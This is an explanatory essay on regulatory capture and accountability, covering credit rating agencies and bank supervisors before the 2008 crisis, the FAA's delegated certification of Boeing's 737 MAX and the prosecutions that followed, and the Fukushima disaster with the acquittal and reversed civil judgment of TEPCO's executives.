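Lenders sold many of their mortgages to investors as securities backed by pools of loans. Investors relied on credit ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The bank issuing a security chose the agency and paid it, so an agency with strict standards could lose business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

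Bad models could also have produced the inflated ratings. The agencies had calibrated their models on years without a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake an honest analyst could have made. An older episode separates the effect of payment from that of the models. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers. When S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that issuer payment makes ratings more generous, but a study of 1970s corporate bonds can't show how much of the far larger error before 2008 had the same cause.

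The Justice Department and a group of states later settled with S&P for $1.375 billion and with Moody's for almost $864 million, but neither settlement penalised an executive.

### Two studies of examiners and lobbying

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a bank's rating depends on who examines it. State and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and use the same rating scale. The law fixes the rotation, so a weak bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010 (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

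Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, so the difference was probably not just due to federal examiners being too harsh.

The researchers attribute the gap between state and federal examiners mainly to state officials' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to differences in staff and money. The results are also consistent with the theory that fees make examiners lenient, because state agencies generally charge the banks they examine, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not charge state banks for examinations. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues named regulatory capture as a partial explanation, but later versions found no support for the revolving door as a cause. The study shows that an overseer's institutional position affects its judgement,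 but not that fees are the reason. It excludes thrifts supervised by the OTS, such as Washington Mutual, which was 30 times larger than the biggest bank in the sample.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared financial firms' lobbying with their mortgage lending between 2000 and 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown fastest. The lobbying lenders were also more likely to be rescued, and their shares rose more than expected when the government announced its bailout.

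Lenders that lobby could be larger or more aggressive in general. Igan and colleagues therefore looked at lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages, and their main results held up. They also compared lenders before and after changes in state lending laws. But a lender that already plans to make risky loans has more reason to lobby against limits on them, so the lobbying may result from the strategy rather than cause it. The study also did not measure whether any supervisor became more lenient in response.

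### Other reasons supervisors failed

Many supervisors made the same mistake without depending on fees from the firms they supervised. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that regulators had seen weak risk management at several large financial institutions, but had not acted forcefully because the firms looked strong and promised improvements. Some of those firms were supervised by the Federal Reserve, which does not need their fees. *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey 2011), written by three members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, points out that Europe also had a credit bubble and bank failures, under different supervisors. Shared error can explain why the OTS underestimated the risk of Washington Mutual's loans, but not why it kept the FDIC from looking at them.

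A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation, because the Office of Thrift Supervision spent 17,825 hours on its 2003 examination of Washington Mutual and more than 31,000 on each of the two that began in 2007.

Legal limits partly explain why the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did not act. A federal law requires supervisors to intervene when a bank's capital falls too low, but Washington Mutual met the capital standard until the day it closed. One examiner complained that the bank's managers wanted "black and white, violations or not" and dismissed the examiners' opinions. Yet the OTS could have issued a formal order against unsafe lending. It issued one in October 2007 over the bank's controls against money laundering.

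### What the executives paid

The OTS had the power to fine or remove executives, but the FDIC pursued Washington Mutual's leaders. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and can sue its former officers for the losses. In 2011 it sued Killinger and two senior colleagues, Stephen Rotella and David Schneider, for $900 million. They settled that December for $64.7 million. The table uses figures from the FDIC.

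| | Claims to pay and benefits given up | Own cash |
|---|---|---|
| Kerry Killinger, chief executive | $7.47m | $275,000 |
| Stephen Rotella, chief operating officer | $11.46m | $100,000 |
| David Schneider, head of home lending | $5.79m | $50,000 |
| All three | $24.7m | $425,000 |

Insurers paid the remaining $39.6 million. The executives' own cash came to less than 1 per cent of the settlement. Levin complained in *Statement by Senator Carl Levin on Settlement of Claims* that insurance and indemnity clauses had shielded them from paying any penalty, which is an overstatement because they also gave up claims to severance, bonuses and retirement pay. Those claims were against a bankrupt company, however, so they may have been worth less than face value.

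An FDIC official told the Los Angeles Times that the agency did not want to "spend a lot of money and end up without a whole lot" (Popper, 2011, *Washington Mutual executives set to settle financial crisis lawsuit*). The same insurance policy usually covers both defence costs and a settlement, so a long trial might have left the FDIC less to collect even if it had won.

Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chief executive, paid much more. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on what companies tell investors, accused him of hiding the risks in Countrywide's loans. He had called one of Countrywide's products "toxic" in an internal email while presenting the company to investors as a careful lender. Between November 2006 and August 2007 he exercised stock options and sold the shares for nearly $140 million.

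In October 2010, Mozilo settled without admitting wrongdoing. He agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty, repay $45 million in gains and never again serve as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC (2010) called the penalty its largest ever against a public company's senior executive. According to the New York Times, Bank of America covered $20 million of the repayment because Countrywide had agreed to indemnify him. Mozilo was left to pay the remaining $47.5 million, about a third of the proceeds of those share sales.

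The FDIC and the SEC did not need the OTS to bring these cases, so they could act even though the OTS, the main supervisor, had been lenient. However, they could do so only after the losses had occurred.

### Why so few executives went to prison

Kareem Serageldin, who ran a global trading business at Credit Suisse, is often described as the only senior Wall Street banker imprisoned over the crisis. In late 2007, as the market collapsed, he and his subordinates overstated the value of mortgage-backed bonds on the bank's books to conceal losses. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2013 and received a 30-month sentence. The case did not punish the lending that had caused the collapse.

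Courts imprisoned executives of smaller firms. Lee Farkas, who chaired the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, received a 30-year sentence in 2011 for a fraud of about $2.9 billion. But federal prosecutors closed their investigations of Mozilo and Washington Mutual that year without charging anyone.

Lanny Breuer, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that prosecutors often could not prove criminal intent beyond reasonable doubt, and that they also had to show that the other side of a deal, often a sophisticated investor, had relied on a false statement. Prosecutors also had the discouraging precedent of a 2009 trial, in which a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers accused of misleading investors, despite emails in which the managers had expressed doubts about their funds. In 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some institutions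 had become so large that prosecuting them could damage the economy.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, answered these arguments in *The Financial Crisis: Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (2014). He wrote that prosecutors in a criminal fraud case need not prove that anyone relied on the lie, and that a jury may find intent if an executive deliberately avoided learning the truth. He argued that Holder's concern applied to companies, since prosecuting a chief executive would not make a bank collapse. Rakoff blamed the lack of prosecutions on competing priorities, such as terrorism and insider trading, and on a growing habit of settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals. He doubted that prosecutors had gone easy on banks in the hope of future jobs, because a famous conviction helps a prosecutor's career.

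Supervisors also sent prosecutors fewer cases. Gretchen Morgenson and Louise Story reported in the New York Times in 2011 that bank regulators had referred 1,837 cases to the Justice Department in 1995 but only 75 in 2006. The OTS had referred none since 2000. The comparison is imperfect because the old referral forms gave way in 1996 to a system in which banks themselves report suspicious activity. But examiners who knew a bank's files were well placed to explain a complicated fraud to prosecutors, and without that help even an independent prosecutor had less chance of proving what an executive knew.

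### Which reforms lasted

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. It also restricted charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders. Other banks can still switch, and the OCC is still funded by fees from the banks it supervises. The agencies revised their agreement in 2010 to give the FDIC better access to banks supervised by other agencies. Congress did not adopt a rule like Britain's, which makes named senior managers answerable for the parts of a bank they run.

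Reforms of the rating agencies achieved less. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign an agency to each new structured security, much as Gujarat later assigned pollution auditors to factories. The final law required a study first. The SEC published it in 2012 but never adopted the scheme, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

Dodd-Frank also exposed the agencies to lawsuits over ratings that issuers quoted in the documents used to sell securities. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those documents to include the ratings for many asset-backed securities, so new sales stalled. Within days, SEC staff told issuers they could leave the ratings out, and later that year extended the exemption indefinitely. The agencies kept their business and avoided most of the new liability.

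## Boeing's 737 MAX: a manufacturer that certified its own aircraft

In US aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the examining, whereas the bank supervisors of the 2000s sent their own examiners to read the loan files. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets its safety rules, but the law has long allowed it to delegate parts of that work. Boeing's staff approved most of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

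### How delegated certification works

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer to do certification work, and they answered to the agency for it. In 2009 Boeing joined a system called Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chose these engineers and they reported to its managers. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office supervising it had just over 40 staff.

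Certification then went through five steps:

1. Boeing divided the aircraft into certification plans, each listing the rules that a part had to meet and how Boeing would show that it met them.
2. The FAA decided which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers ran the tests and wrote the safety assessments.
4. For a delegated plan, other Boeing employees checked this work and approved it in the FAA's name.
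5. The FAA certified the whole aircraft, while a separate group in the agency decided what training pilots would need.

By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The agency was supposed to keep the riskiest work for itself, but it had to judge the risk largely from Boeing's descriptions.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could automatically push the nose back down. The original design worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and needed readings from two kinds of sensor. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it act on a single sensor and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the horizontal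 tail.

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing staff agreed at a 2013 meeting to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA concurred. It also reports that a year earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would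 react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but none told the agency.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA group that set pilot training to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed. That November he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but did not correct what he had told them. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the training group and key certification engineers did not.

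In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. Officials let the MAX keep flying because they expected a reminder to pilots to contain the risk while Boeing wrote a fix, but the second crash came three months after that estimate.

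The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, blames "regulatory capture". The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. These findings are compatible because the process let Boeing decide much of what the FAA learned.

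But a company can deceive an agency it has not captured. The House committee found better evidence of capture in other disputes where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including those over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection of the 787. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated unit, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

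### Lobbying for more delegation

In October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, President Trump signed a law renewing the FAA's authority. The law directed the agency to aim for "full utilization" of delegation and made it harder to take delegated work back from a manufacturer. The New York Times reported a year later that Boeing and its allies had helped shape the wording. The FAA had warned during drafting that the bill would "not be in the best interest of safety".

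This is strong evidence that the industry influenced a law, but the law could not have caused the crashes, because the FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017. The law was also changed too soon to show what harm it might have done.

Congress reversed part of this delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and it may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers may not interfere with employees who act for the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and anyone who knowingly lies to the FAA about it on a manufacturer's behalf can be personally fined and must lose any airline transport pilot's licence. Losing the licence would hurt someone in Forkner's job, but it would have little effect on a chief executive who isn't a pilot.

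The reform left delegation in place. Two months later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still found it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The same month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify some individual aircraft as fit to fly.

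### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that nobody understands a new aircraft as well as the engineers who designed it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back all certification work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even then, the agency would have to recruit many of them from manufacturers.

Delegation had also coincided with a long fall in fatal accidents. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash between February 2009 and the first MAX accident, although an engine failure killed one passenger in April 2018. The inspector general, quoted by HSToday, acknowledged the FAA's historically excellent safety record. This record suggests that delegation does not always produce dangerous aircraft, but it cannot show that delegation was harmless, because better engines, pilot training and collision warnings made flying safer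 over the same period.

The record leaves open who should choose the delegates. Before 2009, Boeing engineers did much of the same work but answered to the FAA for it, so the agency could use their expertise while giving the company's managers less control.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA's training group, and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company at the same time. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charge while the company makes payments and reforms. They drop the charge if the company complies for the agreed period, which was three years for Boeing. If it doesn't comply, they can prosecute it and use the facts it has admitted.

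Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to its airline customers. The fine equalled what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught, so most of the deterrence had to come from the compensation and the cost of the crashes. The agreement also stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

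Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner. They accused him of fraud for hiding the change to MCAS from the FAA, but his lawyers called him a scapegoat and said Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

Prosecutors would have found it even harder to prove that someone above Forkner knew. The House committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Fraud requires intent to deceive, so his ignorance would have been a defence even if it was a failure of management.

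On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. The Justice Department concluded in May that Boeing had breached the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. The table compares that deal with the ones before and after it.

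| | 2021 deferred prosecution | 2024 guilty plea | 2025 non-prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal fine | $243.6m | A further $243.6m | A further $243.6m |
| For victims' families | $500m | Amount left to the judge | $444.5m |
| Safety and compliance spending | No fixed sum | $455m | $455m |
| Who checks compliance | Boeing reports on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant hired by Boeing |
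| Result | Breached, according to prosecutors | Rejected by the judge | In force |

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected to the terms for choosing the monitor and said it was unclear what Boeing had done to breach the first agreement. After the change of administration, prosecutors made a new deal with Boeing that did not require a conviction, and asked him to dismiss the charge. In his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no power to refuse.

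Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. Forkner's acquittal made that a real risk, though Boeing had already admitted the facts and had been willing to plead guilty. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), while dozens of others went to court to stop it. Each victim's estate receives an equal share of the new fund, about $1.28 million.

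The opposing families relied on a law that requires prosecutors to confer with victims. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts the litigation in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the Justice Department had violated this law by negotiating the 2021 agreement without the families, but later found he could offer no remedy. In 2023 the appeals court called their challenge premature. On 31 March 2026 it ruled that the challenge no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the prosecutors from the agreement. It also held that a video call in May 2025 had given the families enough chance to confer about the newer deal.

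In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, so the dismissal stands (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over. The victims had lawyers, a sympathetic judge and a finding that prosecutors had broken the law, but they could not make the prosecutors take Boeing to trial.

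### What the chief executive paid

Dennis Muilenburg ran Boeing during both crashes and lost his job in December 2019. The SEC later accused him of misleading investors by vouching for the MAX's safety after the first crash, when he knew that MCAS posed a safety issue. In September 2022 he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The penalty was less than 2 per cent of the roughly $62 million in shares and pension benefits that Muilenburg had left with. He had earned much of that package before the crashes, and he gave up some unvested shares and received no severance pay. The SEC relied on rules that require proof only of negligence, which may be why it could act against him when criminal prosecutors did not. But those rules protect investors, and the case concerned what he told them rather than how Boeing designed the aircraft.

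### What Delaware law asks of directors

Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They usually must first show that at least half the board could not decide impartially whether to sue, for instance because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

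Most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so the shareholders had to allege bad faith under a rule named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. The rule requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and then to monitor its reports. Directors can be liable if they made no such effort or knowingly ignored warning signs ("red flags"), but not merely because the system worked badly.

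Shareholders rarely won such cases before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell products contaminated with listeria. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Managers complied with food regulations and received inspectors' reports, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was no substitute for a board-level system to monitor a risk central to the business.

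In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied that decision to Boeing. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. She let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against other officers and a challenge to the terms of Muilenburg's exit.

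The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid all of it. The settlement also required Boeing to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate.

Those reforms later helped protect the directors. Shareholders sued again after the door plug blew off, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August. The new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The reports described problems with suppliers, missing records and repairs, but she found that none warned of continuing legal violations or a disaster that required the board to act. She wrote that Delaware law does not make directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

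The two rulings show how little the duty requires. It can make a board start monitoring safety, but a board that receives regular reports and tries to respond is usually protected from liability even if its aircraft are unsafe. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes the second ruling as stricter towards shareholders than other recent cases. Three public pension funds have appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court, as Corso (2026) reported in November in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*.

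### Why private suits can work where a regulator has not

Boeing's shareholders could sue without permission from the FAA or the Justice Department. Claimants usually have to plead a case before they can demand the evidence for it, but Delaware partly solves this problem by letting shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records before they sue. Boeing handed over more than 44,000 documents before the first suit, and these showed how seldom its board had discussed safety.

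Victims' families can sue too. Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in return the families gave up claims for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Trials therefore decide only how much compensation Boeing owes. The first jury awarded $28.45 million to one victim's family in November 2025. By August 2026 another family was preparing for the third trial over the crash (Wood, 2026, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*). These awards cost Boeing money, but no executive has to pay them or explain a decision to the jury.

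In 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had let investors sue Boeing as a group over its alleged concealment of safety problems, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Suing separately may cost many small investors more than they lost.

Delaware, too, depends partly on the companies its courts judge. Fees and taxes from companies registered there supply more than a fifth of the state's revenue, and a company can move its registration elsewhere. After several well-known companies left or threatened to leave, the legislature passed a law in March 2025 that limits shareholders mostly to inspecting formal documents such as board minutes. Shareholders can still sue when a regulator does nothing, but they will find it harder to learn what managers knew and did not tell the board.

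## Fukushima: a captured nuclear regulator and a record judgment that was reversed

Insurers paid the whole of the Boeing directors' settlement. A Japanese court went much further and ordered four former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant's defences. The water knocked out the cooling systems, three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people lost their homes. A higher court reversed the order in 2025.

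### How the commission found capture

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the accident. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the power companies had captured their regulators.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected the plants, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Staff rotated between regulating and promoting the industry, so few became safety experts, and an inspector who obstructed the ministry's promoters might soon be working with them again. Retired officials also took posts in the industry, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 the ministry counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over the previous 50 years, little more than one a year. These moves alone would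 not support the commission's finding.

The companies also knew far more about their plants than the inspectors did. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) reports that TEPCO eventually admitted submitting false technical data at least 200 times between 1977 and 2002. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found a crack in a Fukushima reactor's steam dryer, and TEPCO told him to cover it up. He reported this to the government, which left TEPCO to deal with the problem itself, and he lost his job.

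The commission's best evidence concerned rules that officials and companies had put off together. In the early 1990s, safety officials decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electric power, and asked the companies to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents. By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could black out the plant, but NISA ordered no protection. NISA told companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but let TEPCO move the deadline for its final report from 2009 to 2016.

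This is stronger evidence of capture than the Boeing case, because the regulator knew of the danger and still let the company decide how quickly to act. It is less certain that a stricter regulator would have prevented the meltdown. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The actual tsunami was larger than the one experts had predicted and came from a wider front, so a sea wall built to the prediction would probably not have kept it out. One of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, dissented at length.

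### What TEPCO's executives knew

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body estimated a 20 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. The chance for any one stretch of the trench was about 6 per cent, and the body later gave its estimate a low grade for reliability. That August NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima, but gave way when a TEPCO engineer objected. He wrote in an email, which came out years later in litigation, that he had resisted for about 40 minutes.

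TEPCO finally made the calculation in March 2008, while checking the plant against the new guidelines. It found that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for 5.7 metres, and its main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO derived the figure from the government's 2002 assessment using its own model of the site, although JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a similar figure to the assessment itself.

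In June 2008 engineers reported the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive who later became a vice-president. In July he put their plan for countermeasures on hold and had the question referred to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. In February 2009 the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting where a manager mentioned that some people expected a tsunami of about 14 metres. Ichiro Takekuro, another vice-president, also learned of the estimate. TEPCO did not give it to NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

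Muto could say that experts disagreed and that he had asked for a second opinion. But power companies had funded the civil engineers' tsunami work and employed many members of the committee that did it. Muto also ordered no temporary protection while the committee studied the question.

The sums make the delay look worse. Avoiding even a 1 per cent chance of losing 13.32 trillion yen is worth about 133 billion yen, and staff thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions. This comparison assumes the wall would have worked and uses a loss that nobody had calculated in 2008. TEPCO also had less reason than the public to count the whole loss. Johnson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mark Ramseyer, who argues that limited liability made it profitable to build reactors that could not survive expected earthquakes, because a bankrupt company would not pay for most of the damage.

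### Citizens who overruled the prosecutors

In June 2012, 1,324 Fukushima residents filed a criminal complaint against 33 TEPCO executives and government officials. Japanese prosecutors usually bring a case only if they are almost sure to win, and in September 2013 they declined to charge anyone. They had not used search warrants or made arrests, and they moved the case from Fukushima to Tokyo a few hours before announcing the decision.

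The move mattered because Japan lets citizens review a decision not to prosecute. A Prosecution Review Commission consists of 11 people chosen at random from the local electoral roll. Since a reform in 2009, it has been able to force a trial:

1. A victim or a suitable representative asks the commission to review the case.
2. The commission questions the prosecutors and can call witnesses. At least eight members must vote that an indictment is proper.
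3. If the prosecutors still refuse, a second review takes place, and eight votes are again needed.
4. A court then appoints private lawyers to file the charges and conduct the prosecution.

Moving the case meant that residents of Tokyo rather than Fukushima would sit on the commission. Johnson and colleagues think prosecutors moved it because they did not want anyone charged. The prosecutors replied that the executives lived in Tokyo and that moving the case would keep decisions consistent. The Tokyo commission still voted twice for an indictment, and in February 2016 the appointed lawyers charged Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto with professional negligence causing death and injury.

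Such trials seldom end in conviction. By the time of the TEPCO verdict, commissions had forced only nine prosecutions, involving 13 people, and courts had convicted two of the defendants: a small-town mayor fined about $90 for assault and a teacher who had injured a pupil in a judo class. Critics conclude that the prosecutors were right to refuse weak cases. The commissions also influence which cases prosecutors bring themselves. From 2002 to 2017, prosecutors changed their minds in 22 per cent of the cases a commission sent back to them, up from 7 per cent over the preceding half-century.

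### The acquittals

The charges concerned 44 patients who died after a forced evacuation, mostly from a hospital near the plant, and 13 people injured in explosions. To convict, the Tokyo District Court had to find that the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami and had a duty to prevent its consequences. The executives said they had not managed day-to-day operations and had trusted the staff responsible for safety. DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* quotes Takekuro telling the court, "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure."

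The court acquitted all three in September 2019. It doubted the reliability of the 2002 assessment, on which the 15.7-metre estimate rested. It reasoned that work begun in 2008 might not have been finished by March 2011, so only a shutdown would certainly have prevented the accident. It held that the executives had no duty to order a shutdown on such uncertain evidence, and that the law at the time did not require absolute safety.

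Johnson and colleagues reject all three arguments. Their best objection is that TEPCO had cheaper options than a shutdown, such as moving emergency power supplies to higher ground or putting them in watertight rooms. They also cite the Onagawa plant further north, which survived a tsunami of the same size, but Onagawa stood on higher ground from the start, so its survival does not show what TEPCO should have done in 2008. Tokai No. 2, a plant south of Fukushima, is a better comparison. A witness told the court that its operator had made some buildings more watertight after considering the same 2002 assessment.

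The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, again because it found the tsunami unforeseeable (Claims Journal, *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster*, 2023). Katsumata's case ended when he died in October 2024. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal against the other two in March 2025. Their acquittals became final when the appointed lawyers did not contest that decision (The Japan Times, 2025), and nobody has been convicted over the accident.

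The trial still revealed emails, internal memos and testimony that the prosecutors' refusal would have kept from the public. This evidence showed who had heard about the tsunami estimate and when, and people suing TEPCO could then use it in the civil courts.

### The judgment for 13 trillion yen

TEPCO's shareholders had started a derivative suit in March 2012, after the company's own auditors refused to sue. Hamabe explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that such suits are rare in Japan because claimants have no general right to demand an opponent's documents before trial. The publicity around Fukushima gave these shareholders evidence that others would have lacked. They sued five former directors for more than 23 trillion yen, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

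In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found four of them liable: Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president, Masataka Shimizu. Judge Yoshihide Asakura found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami, as Fortune (2022) reported. The court considered the 2002 assessment a credible warning. It held that directors of a company whose accidents could devastate a region owe a duty of care that goes beyond obeying the regulations. It accepted that asking the civil engineers for advice was reasonable, but faulted the directors for leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime. Making the main buildings watertight would have taken about two years and would probably have prevented the disaster.

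The four men could never have paid the award. If each had paid a billion yen, about $7 million at the time, TEPCO would have recovered 0.03 per cent of it. For someone facing bankruptcy, a judgment for 13 trillion yen is no worse than one for 13 billion, so the size of the award did little to increase the deterrent.

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment. The court accepted that the executives knew of the assessment but held that it was not "pressing data" requiring immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The table shows how the courts treated the same warning.

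| Court and date | Type of case | View of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019 | Criminal | Doubtful reliability | Three acquitted |
| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Civil | Credible, required action | Four liable |
| Tokyo High Court, 2023 | Criminal | Did not make the tsunami foreseeable | Acquittals upheld |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Criminal | Did not show a realistic possibility of a giant tsunami | Acquittals upheld |
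| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Civil | One expert opinion among several | Nobody liable |

A civil court might find executives liable after a criminal court had acquitted them because the civil standard of proof is lower. The High Court applied that same civil standard, so the standard of proof can't explain the reversal. The two civil courts disagreed about how seriously a careful director should have taken the warning.

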